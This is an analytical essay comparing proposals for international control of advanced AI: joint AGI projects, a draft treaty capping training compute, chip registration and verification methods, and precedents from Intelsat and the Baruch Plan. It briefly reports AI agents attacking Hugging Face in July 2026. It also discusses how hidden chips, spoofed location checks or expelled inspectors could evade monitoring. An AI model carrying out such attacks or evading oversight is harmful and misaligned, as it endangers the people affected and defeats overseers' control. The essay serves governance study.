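Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes share control of a valuable technology that it could have built alone. Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge that AGI is different. It would be worth far more, which could make agreement easier, since even a small share would be worth a fortune. Its military uses would also matter much more. The armed forces of the 1960s built their own satellite systems and left civilian traffic to Intelsat, but a model that can do almost any task is much harder to keep civilian. American rules on military technology already made it difficult for Intelsat to obtain technical information.

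Governments also had far more control over satellites than they have over AI. American agencies developed much of the satellite technology, and the government owned the only rockets that could launch the satellites. Private companies lead AI development and own nearly all the chips. But the United States needs its allies more than it did in 1964, because it relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines to make chips. This gives the allies more bargaining power, though it may also lead them to hold out for better terms.

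A more serious difference is that the allies in 1964 could safely wait. Intelsat's second treaty took power from the strongest member because that member was losing its advantage. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the first project to build it might become a de facto world government. The project could automate the economy and disarm its rivals, and others would keep only the power it chose to leave them. The American lead would then be growing when the definitive treaty came due, and that treaty might have to take power from a country whose rivals could no longer catch up. Hadshar and MacAskill accept that the United States might be less willing to trade later influence for early control if it expected its lead to grow in this way.

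Rival satellite systems were also harmless. Intersputnik took some customers from Intelsat, but a rival AGI project that cut corners could cause a catastrophe for everyone. An AGI version of Intelsat would need to enforce its monopoly, which Intelsat never really had to do.

### Why Washington might agree

According to MacAskill, if the United States shared the project, other countries would pay part of the cost, their researchers would be less reluctant to work on it, and American experts who distrust their own government might join more readily. The chip countries could promise to give the project priority for chips and help increase production. He says they could also make threats, for example to withhold chipmaking machines, supply China instead, close their markets or build a rival project. Airbus is the precedent for a rival project, since several European countries created it partly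 to avoid an American monopoly in airliners.

He admits that many of these threats now seem very unlikely, and distinguishes two scenarios. In one, American leaders think AI will be about as important as electricity or the internet. Sharing costs then matters most, and they have little reason to accept anything unusual. In the other, they think an intelligence explosion is possible, in which AI rapidly improves AI. They might take seriously a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency within a year, or an economy that doubles every year. They would then accept much larger costs, and allies who feared losing all their power would make more extreme threats.

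An international project is more likely in the second scenario, but MacAskill thinks something like the first is more probable. He suggests making political leaders more aware that an intelligence explosion could happen soon, but this might not have the effect he wants. President Trump already believes that whoever wins AI wins everything and that the United States is ahead. A leader who believes both may see less reason to share.

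Timing is also a problem, because the allies' threat to withhold equipment is strongest before the United States has enough chips to build AGI. American leaders may not become convinced of an intelligence explosion until those chips are already running. If the allies wait until then to form a coalition, they may have lost most of their leverage, which supports MacAskill's advice to form one in advance.

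MacAskill has become less sure of the idea since he first wrote it up. In the newsletter edition, he gives more weight to the possibilities that the intelligence explosion will be fairly muted and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. He doesn't plan to pursue the research further. He still tentatively considers an international project the most desirable feasible option, though he worries about bureaucracy, the concentration of power and how unusual the arrangement would be.

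### Designs closer to and further from the present

Bostrom's Open Global Investment model changes the least. Companies keep developing AGI under government regulation, but people, funds and governments worldwide can buy shares in them. When he posted the paper on an online forum, Bostrom called the model "basically the status quo" and said he did not have high conviction in it. He leaves open whether there should be one company or several.

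In Bostrom's fullest example, a single American company has three classes of share, which carry one, ten and 1,000 votes. Anyone may buy the first class, while the others might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a responsible AI framework. Foreign governments, including rivals, may invest up to a limit, perhaps 20 per cent for any one country. The American government regulates the company but promises not to nationalise it. The company spreads its data centres across several countries to make seizure harder. Bostrom hopes that rich and powerful shareholders will defend the company's independence.

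He also argues that this would be fairer than an American government project. On the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, he estimates that world share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92. A project whose benefits and control were shared equally, but only among Americans, would score 0.96. Both figures are very high, and the comparison doesn't apply to Intelsat for AGI, which reserves some equity for other countries. The main advantages of Bostrom's plan over Intelsat for AGI are speed, private funding and reliance on existing company law. A disadvantage for other countries is that most of the tax would go to the United States.

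Brundage's "CERN for AI" takes its name from the European physics laboratory whose member states jointly pay for its instruments. Companies and governments would first work together on secure chips and data centres, then pool safety research and agree on a plan for scaling AI up. Once that was done, they would combine their computing power to build systems well beyond human intelligence, and finally distribute weaker versions around the world. He puts security first because otherwise thieves could take whatever the project built.

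Brundage proposes a more gradual start than MacAskill does. One company contributes 1 per cent of its computing power, another matches it, the first raises its share to 3 per cent, and so on, so that nobody takes a large risk at any one moment. Participants could also sign commitments that take effect only when enough others have signed. The United States would ideally lead from the beginning, and China could not stay out for long. Brundage says he is unsure about military uses, and he leaves to others the question of who would profit. He grants that his plan resembles the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy.

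The second stage could also stand alone. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered an international project limited to safety research. They worried that companies might not give the project enough access to their models, and that it could draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where they are needed.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the proposal furthest from present institutions. The consortium would have one highly secure facility, perhaps in Singapore, which would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to keep training runs below a threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty and a tenth of the level at which European law presumes systemic risk. Cloud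 companies would enforce the threshold at first, and governments would later track chips and control their export.

MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and look for designs they could prove safe. They would move on to more capable models only if they succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait. Staff would work in separate compartments under close surveillance. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets, but Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project passed on the bomb's design.

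Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly do not address political feasibility. They imagine the United States and a few other countries first banning large training runs at home, then building a treaty on those bans.

| Design | Who builds AGI | First change needed | What keeps rivals out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Global Investment | One or more public companies | Companies open their shares to the world; governments promise not to seize them | Nothing in the version with many companies; licences and chip controls in the version with one |
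| CERN for AI | A growing group of companies and countries | Firms share work on security | Its lead in talent and computing power, and perhaps later a legal ban |
| Intelsat for AGI | Companies under contract to a treaty body | Nine countries agree to finance and control one project | Members' ban on unapproved large runs; trade exclusion for others |
| MAGIC | One international laboratory | Leading countries stop large training runs | A worldwide ban and control of chips |

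Someone who expects AGI within a few years has a reason to prefer the designs in the upper rows, since a new treaty body might come too late. But those designs do less to stop a race. Bostrom replies that a monopoly requires rivals to give up their own projects under any of these designs. If the United States and China became willing to do that for a treaty body, they might also do it for a company in which both held shares. He concedes that China might find an intergovernmental project easier to accept. This seems likely, because a government that closes its laboratories could more easily defend the decision to its people if it had a seat on a treaty body's board than if it owned shares in an American company.

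### Does one project concentrate too much power?

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Hadshar and Tom Davidson thought it very unclear whether merging the West's AGI efforts would be good or bad overall. They tentatively guessed that it would be bad, because it would increase the risk that a few people gain too much power. When several companies have comparable systems, none can easily dominate the others or the government. A single project has no such domestic competitors, so whoever controls it faces fewer checks.

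A merger might also slow the race less than its supporters hope. Teams within one project can still race each other, as Hadshar and Davidson note, and governments can restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition sometimes improves safety, because it gives companies a reason to look for faults in their rivals' systems. Hadshar and Davidson recommended working to improve whichever arrangement comes about, rather than trying to make a merger more likely.

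In reply, Brundage argues for separating where capabilities are located from who has power over them. For example, many countries share control of CERN's single laboratory, and governments require electricity monopolies to serve everyone. He would let governments and the public help set the rules for the AI's behaviour, require wide agreement for the biggest decisions, and perhaps give some decisions to randomly chosen people.

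His examples are weaker than they look. CERN's members have had little reason to seize it, because a particle accelerator can't be used to conquer a country. Electricity companies obey regulators because the state is stronger than they are. An AGI project might become stronger than the states that supervise it, and a rule about who must sign off would then need something like the kill switches to enforce it.

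MacAskill's reply relies on the number of governments involved. Each member of a coalition fears domination by the others and will demand checks. Few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so most of a group are unlikely to want it. The argument holds only to the extent that the other members can stop the largest one, which is why the missing founders' rule and the kill switches matter so much.

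He prefers a coalition of democracies to a global body partly because 64 per cent of respondents in a survey of 24 countries approved of rule by a strongman or the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31 per cent, which is still a concern for a body that might come to govern the world.

Forethought argues that company boards have never had to govern political power, and that without a merger, a chief executive whose company built AGI first could outwit or ignore them. If the government then stepped in, it would take over the project in a hurry and without allies. Bostrom thinks it is safer to have a company and a government that can obstruct each other.

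An intermediate design from online discussions would have one closely monitored project carry out the largest training runs and stay out of all other business, while several companies competed to turn its models into products. This would prevent the project from charging monopoly prices or using its profits for lobbying. But it would still have the most capable models before anyone else, and it is unclear whether its supervisors could keep it within such narrow limits.

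Much of this disagreement is about how quickly the leading developer will pull ahead of the others. If several companies stay close in capability, merging them removes a check that already works, and regulated competition looks better. If one company is going to leave the others behind, power will be concentrated with or without a merger, and a partial veto for eight allied governments is better than no veto. MacAskill's growing doubts about a large intelligence explosion therefore weaken his case for the project.

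## How could worldwide limits on AI computing be set up?

Limits on AI computing could stop large training runs worldwide without a joint laboratory. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to set such limits, with fifteen articles and commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while people kept using existing models.

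The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits on AI training without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign anything like it.

### Two governments with a veto

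An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body led by a director-general would handle the technical rules, and either Council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the director-general could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

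Other countries can join, and the Council may invite some of them to its debates. But amendments need only the Council's consensus, so if Brazil joined, for example, two foreign governments could change its obligations without its consent.

The two countries get this position because they lead in AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both paused and ignored everyone else, a third party would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect most other states to join under American and Chinese influence, and the draft encourages this by letting members trade AI chips with each other but not with outsiders. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

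The veto causes a serious problem with challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. The draft borrows the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Under the draft, an inspection instead needs the Council's consensus, so China or the United States could block any inspection on its own territory. The inspected country also has to approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

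Each of the two powers would keep its own intelligence effort and receive everything the Technical Body learned. That would help, but it wouldn't settle suspicions that require an inspection. Copying the chemical weapons rule more closely would fix this, because with two members, both would have to object to block an inspection.

### What people could still train

Under the draft, anyone may do a training run below 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must give inspectors supervised access to its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The draft forbids larger runs, though the Technical Body can make exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology.

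Models trained before the treaty need their own rule. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The draft lets people keep using these models but caps further training of them at 10²³ FLOP.

The ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would make it illegal to repeat the training run for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft, also set its ban at 10²⁴ but began regulation at 10²¹. MAGIC suggested the same ceiling. The match between these proposals is weak evidence that 10²⁴ is the right figure, because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and say they deliberately guessed low.

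Owners must also keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would notice the rule. The limit fits the training thresholds. If each chip performs 9.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them reach 10²⁴ FLOP in

10²⁴ / (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or two years. They reach 10²² in about a week. Someone with 16 hidden chips could easily evade the monitoring rule but would need a lot of patience to break the ban.

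### Why the draft restricts research

A limit on chips alone would become less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

They worry even more about sudden jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress at once. An entirely different approach to AI might hardly need special chips. Inspectors would have some warning if steady progress weakened the limits, but either kind of jump could make the limits obsolete before they noticed.

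The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on training spread over many small sites, and on better AI chips and better ways of making them. The Technical Body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on a specific application, such as drug discovery, stays unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. This boundary would be hard to enforce, because a mathematical technique that speeds up the training of a protein model may well do the same for a language model.

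The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set a precedent by making information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. But AI know-how has already spread much further. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, while tens of millions of people may know the basics. They propose that officials interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. These methods might well expose a large secret laboratory, but Scher and colleagues admit that a few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

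### Withdrawal and the use of force

A country may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable all its covered clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues found no such condition in earlier treaties. They added it partly because North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

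If a country keeps its chips anyway, or if anyone else seems to be building superintelligence, the draft permits "Protective Actions". A member with credible evidence may sabotage the project over the internet, seize the chips, or attack the hardware with military force. Except in an emergency, it must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is gone. The other members promise not to treat a proportionate action as aggression.

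The Council reviews each action afterwards, but because it acts by consensus, a member that had used force could apparently block a finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues argue that states would act this way with or without a treaty, and that writing the rules down makes the threat more credible and abuse less likely. Their precedents are the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. These cases suggest that a great power might bomb a smaller country's data centre, but they are little evidence of whether the United States and China would bomb each other's.

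Whether the two powers keep to the treaty depends mostly on whether their governments believe superintelligence would kill their own citizens. As long as both believe this, neither has much reason to build it. If one stops believing it, the other can do little to enforce the treaty without risking a war.

### Six stages

An appendix to the draft describes how governments might set up these limits. Scher and colleagues call it "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation", but they also use it to show that work could start before leaders want the full treaty.

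| Stage | What happens | What has to change first | Does the draft explain the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declarations | The two presidents rule out some uses of AI and promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with it; both begin tracking chips | Leaders must want a joint statement | Partly: it builds on their 2024 agreement about nuclear weapons |
| 2. Disclosure | Secure channels, yearly confidential reports on important systems and data centres, warnings before large training runs | Each side must trust the other not to exploit the reports | Partly: the reports leave out model weights and algorithms |
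| 3. Commitments | Talks on the full set of limits; tests of the inspection methods | Both must prefer a halt to trying to win | Hardly |
| 4. Treaty in force | Governments apply the limits and inspect each other | Legislatures, courts and companies must accept them | Partly: it lists legal precedents |
| 5. Preparation | Work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and concentrated power | Governments must pay for it and keep up the halt | Hardly |
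| 6. Superintelligence | The world builds it safely | Somebody must decide that it is safe | Partly: it suggests conditions |

By late 2026 the two governments had parts of the first two stages in place. Their incident channel belongs to the second, and their vague agreement on human control of weapons resembles part of the first. They had made no public promise about AI attacks on infrastructure, and had not agreed to report on their systems or to warn each other before large training runs. The United States tracks chips, but does so to keep them from China.

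The step from disclosure to binding commitments is by far the hardest. During the second stage, a government that dislikes how things are going can stop sending reports and lose little. After the third, the United States is on its way to giving up a lead that its president considers decisive, China is preparing to stop while it is still behind, and both expect foreign inspectors in their data centres.

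The first two stages prepare the technical side of this step, since two governments that have already exchanged data centre locations and tested some equipment can write a better treaty. But nothing in those stages is designed to persuade leaders to sign one, so the motive has to come from elsewhere. Scher and colleagues believe that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough. The yearly reports might reveal something frightening, but one side might equally learn from them that it was winning or had almost caught up.

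As an intermediate step, the American government could tell every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses American chips to stop training above some limit during negotiations. It would say that it will lift the pause if other countries refuse to match it. This would give Beijing something concrete to respond to, while the United States would give up less and could reverse the decision.

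Building confidence slowly can also make the limits harder to enforce. The START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3⁹, or nearly 20,000, in that time. Scher and colleagues warn that delay also spreads chips more widely and gives states time to build secret sites. Their staged route matches how arms control usually happens, but it may well take too long for the resulting treaty to work.

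Turning commitments into a treaty in force requires domestic politics, which the appendix leaves out. Friedman makes this objection to a similar scenario, pointing out that American laboratories and data centres are private property, that Congress controls legislation and spending, and that courts would hear the owners' claims. The draft does offer some legal tools. The government could take over chips for public use if it paid compensation, and Congress has passed laws to carry out arms control treaties before. It did so for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, five years after the United States signed.

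The last stage would need someone to judge safety. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest include an alignment field with years of successes, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, and a development project under worldwide monitoring. So their compute regime would probably end in something close to the single project. If lifting the limits required consensus in the Council, either the United States or China could prolong the halt indefinitely.

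### Finding the chips

Chips have to be found before they can be monitored, so the draft has each country locate its own clusters, starting with the largest, while foreign inspectors watch. The timetable, in another appendix, is roughly based on how long a cluster of each size would need to complete a forbidden run.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration |
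|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For 1,000 H100-equivalents, the calculation is

10²⁴ / (1,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.0 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.7 days.

Inspectors who register the cluster by day 10 therefore arrive just before it could finish. (The same run took 29 days in an earlier example, which assumed arithmetic at half the speed and 40 per cent efficiency instead of 50.)

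This works only for clusters at the bottom of each size range. A cluster of 5,000 also has until day 10, but it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.3 days and could complete four such runs by then. Each run would probably produce only something comparable to the models of 2025, so the greater danger is a large cluster that stays hidden for months.

The deadlines are also inconsistent. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to consolidate every cluster above the limit, while the appendix allows two years for the smallest of them. The longer period is more believable because small clusters may be hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult.

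Officials can detect large computing sites by their power use. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 need 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellite images can show the substations and the heat. Inspectors could visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which also use a lot of power, to check for hidden chips. For medium-sized clusters, officials would compare declarations with the sales records of chipmakers and server companies and interview technicians. For the smallest, they would rely on whistleblowers, undercover purchases, and offers to buy the chips.

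Owners could keep their chips. A large data centre would stay in place and be monitored, while a company with a few dozen chips might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Smuggled chips could make the chip count inaccurate. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If investigators found 99 per cent of them, between 1,000 and 10,000 would still be missing. A thousand chips in one place could complete a forbidden training run every 12 days.

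### What inspectors could check in 2026

Physical inspection of data centres is the most mature method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as "currently deployable", although it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The same survey describes Brundage and colleagues' scale of assurance for AI audits. The highest level, which they consider not yet feasible, combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception. Rivals who distrust each other would probably want something near that level.

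Methods for verifying a chip's location are somewhat less advanced. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspections as established and video tours directed by an auditor as relatively established. It also describes a less intrusive method, classed as novel, that measures how quickly a chip replies to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Someone trying to cheat can only add delay, so the method can prove that a chip is near a server in Singapore, for example. It fails if someone can copy the chip's secret key onto another machine that replies in its place.

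Checking what a chip is doing is harder. One approach is for inspectors to allow only slow network connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that only run a finished one, so the owner could still serve customers but couldn't train efficiently. This holds for the methods of 2025 but might not for later ones.

Another approach is to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to do this when neither side trusts the other's hardware. Inspectors could then compare this raw evidence with the work the owner declared. The method does not help find undeclared clusters.

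Mechanisms built into chips could eventually replace many inspection visits. Scher and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate that versions able to resist secret cheating by a state would take two to five years to develop. In 2025 they had seen little progress, so they still expected it to take another two to five years. Until such mechanisms exist, the draft requires owners either to accept on-site inspectors or to switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify.

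Most of this research deals with engineering rather than politics. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for international agreements, examines only technical feasibility and leaves out consumer graphics chips as well as legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Export controls may provide some practical experience because, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out, the same checks could later serve an AI treaty. But a Chinese company that installs a location check to satisfy American export rules gives Beijing no comparable information about American chips.

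In 2026, inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre and, with enough staff, watch it closely. They could not yet monitor its use remotely with much confidence, and for undeclared sites they would depend on intelligence services and informers.

### Cheating and breakout

Critics may reasonably ask whether the draft makes breakout too quick, since it keeps the world's AI chips in working order. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, it could, on the same assumptions as before, train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit, in about 117 days. With a million, it would need 12 days. Everyone would know immediately, so the treaty would depend on how fast other governments responded. Sanctions might begin to hurt within four months, but governments could hardly agree on them in 12 days.

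Scher and colleagues accept that destroying the chips and the factories would be safer on this point, since a cheater might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They kept the chips because existing AI is useful and because they think strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. The draft treaty lets the Council limit chip production so that stockpiles don't grow. Scher and colleagues also mention kill switches that would let each power shut off the other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. The licensed chips would help a great deal against a sudden breakout, but they left both ideas out of the treaty to keep it simple.

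Nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would take, so nobody can say whether 117 days is a real breakout time. The actual time could be much longer, or it could be shorter if a cheater had secretly found better methods.

The draft also lets people run existing models freely because, as of August 2025, these did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could do so, or could cause a catastrophe simply by running, a treaty would also have to control their use, which is more intrusive and may not be possible. Running existing models looks less safe now than it did in 2025, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were models already in operation. A treaty that began today would probably have to restrict some of what such models may do, as well as limit the training of new ones.

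Others object to halting work indefinitely. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario discussed earlier in which China accepts an American president's offer, countries delay superintelligence only until 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the scenario's creators expect a complete and permanent pause to collapse within years or decades, possibly at a worse moment, and think the chance of a successful secret project grows the longer the pause lasts. Under their plan, countries would declare their computing power and temporarily pause new training. Companies in several countries would then scale up slowly under verification, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

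Scher and colleagues reply that a treaty designed for a long halt can end early, whereas a five-year treaty may expire before anyone has solved alignment. They concede that leaders may one day have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. The research ban is meant to delay that choice, since a covert team would also have to work without the world's open research. This is a fair answer if the ban works, but the ban is the hardest part of the treaty for inspectors to check.

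*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the slower-growth plan for explaining at length how governments could see all computing but giving no procedure for deciding what to allow. The draft treaty has such a procedure, but it consists largely of two vetoes. For example, its permission rule for medium-sized runs would let an American inspector stop any such run in China, and a Chinese inspector stop any such run in the United States.

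Opponents of the AI 2040 scenario have also called chip tracking a "global panopticon", which *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects. A register of clusters that cost half a million dollars would be much less intrusive than a panopticon. The interviews and job monitoring for researchers come closer to what the critics fear.

### Routes that start elsewhere

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, has three phases. In the first, countries immediately pass laws that prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. These laws forbid AI that improves other AI and systems that can escape their environment, and require licences for models above a certain size. The second phase creates international institutions to keep rivalry from destroying these rules. In the third, scientists work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human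 control.

Any country could pass the first laws alone, but those laws would not stop "anyone" for 20 years unless China took part from the beginning. The plan therefore needs a solution to rivalry in its first phase but doesn't provide one until its second.

It also relies on national regulators that are adequately independent of politics, which China's system makes unlikely. Local officials could also obstruct enforcement, as they did during the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, when governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A province proud of its AI laboratory could do something similar. China's civil nuclear industry offers a better model, since inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work there alongside Chinese agencies that are competent but not independent.

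*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes starting with countries that already cooperate, the United States and its democratic allies. They would use their lead in AI to promote its peaceful uses and reduce its dangers, as President Eisenhower did with nuclear technology in Atoms for Peace, the 1953 speech that inspired the essay's title. In a podcast about the essay, Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja (2024) discuss how these countries would get their leverage from regulating the AI supply chain, much of which runs through their own companies.

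In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify whether each jurisdiction regulates AI properly, leaving the inspection of companies to individual states. Members could then restrict trade with states that failed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites this approach. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), by Haydn Belfield, applies a similar idea to chips, so that a state without certified regulation could not import advanced ones. In his plan for a joint allied project, Belfield puts agreements with adversaries in the last phase.

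A US rule from the end of the Biden administration sorted countries in a related way. It let close allies buy chips with almost no limits, barred sales to countries under arms embargoes, and placed a large group of countries in between (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration signalled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect. A country's tier depended largely on its relations with the United States. Certification would instead use a standard that any government could try to meet, which neutral countries might find easier to accept.

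| Route | First step | Does it need China at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | A declaration by the American and Chinese leaders | Yes |
| *AI 2040* | A verified deal between the two governments | Yes |
| *A Narrow Path* | National bans and licences | Not for the first laws, but yes for a 20-year halt |
| *Chips for Peace* | Allied regulation of the supply chain | No |
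| Certification of jurisdictions | Common standards among willing states | No |

The routes that don't include China could start sooner, but they probably couldn't produce a halt. If a Chinese company would catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone, an allied coalition can impose safety rules that delay its developers by a few months, but not much more. Tighter chip controls might extend that lead for a while, but they also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Once China can make enough of them, it would lose little by refusing certification.

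## Do such regimes come about by steps or after a shock?

Any proposed route to limits on AI needs an explanation of why a government would later sign what it refuses today. In one explanation, governments exchange reports, get used to each other's inspectors and accept a little more each time. In the other, a crisis suddenly makes leaders willing to do what seemed unthinkable, and they adopt whatever plan is ready. Scher and colleagues rely on both. They lay out a staged build-up but also want a full text ready for the moment when world leaders decide to act. MacAskill drafted his treaty partly in case such a moment comes.

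ControlAI, the campaign group behind *A Narrow Path*, argues in *Cold War to Code War* that such regimes come about by steps. Its example is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s, which did not fully succeed in reducing nuclear arsenals but helped lead to later treaties that went further. The first American-Soviet treaty to eliminate missiles came in 1987, 15 years after the first agreement from those talks. The atomic bomb is the best test of the other explanation, that such regimes follow a shock.

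### A plan in ten weeks

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that radical proposals get a serious hearing when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that ordinary politics has broken down. Both conditions held in 1945, when the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August ended the most destructive war in history. By November the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada had called for international control of atomic energy, and in December the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission. The physicist Niels Bohr had urged the same idea on Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, but Roosevelt mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk.

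No detailed plan for controlling atomic energy internationally existed in January 1946, when the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson. The committee turned to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, one of the five, supplied most of the physics. The consultants finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, less than ten weeks after Byrnes appointed the committee.

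The consultants did not believe that inspectors could control atomic energy if countries ran dangerous plants themselves. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease all the useful uranium and thorium in the world, run the plants that could make bomb material, and do its own research on weapons. This would make inspectors' work much easier, because any uranium mine outside the Authority's control would break the rules, whatever its stated purpose. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly thought nobody could use in a bomb. The Authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would have plants of their own.

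President Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and added punishments that no country could veto. In his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He thought a veto would waste too much of that time. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann considered the dispute pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could threaten war however the Security Council voted.

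### Who would disarm first

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | The Authority surveys uranium and thorium everywhere, including the Soviet Union | All countries ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Later | The Authority takes over dangerous plants, stage by stage | Countries work out how to check compliance |
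| Last | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock | |
| If the plan collapses early | The United States still has its bombs and knows where Soviet uranium is | The United States has no bombs, and the secret Soviet programme continues |

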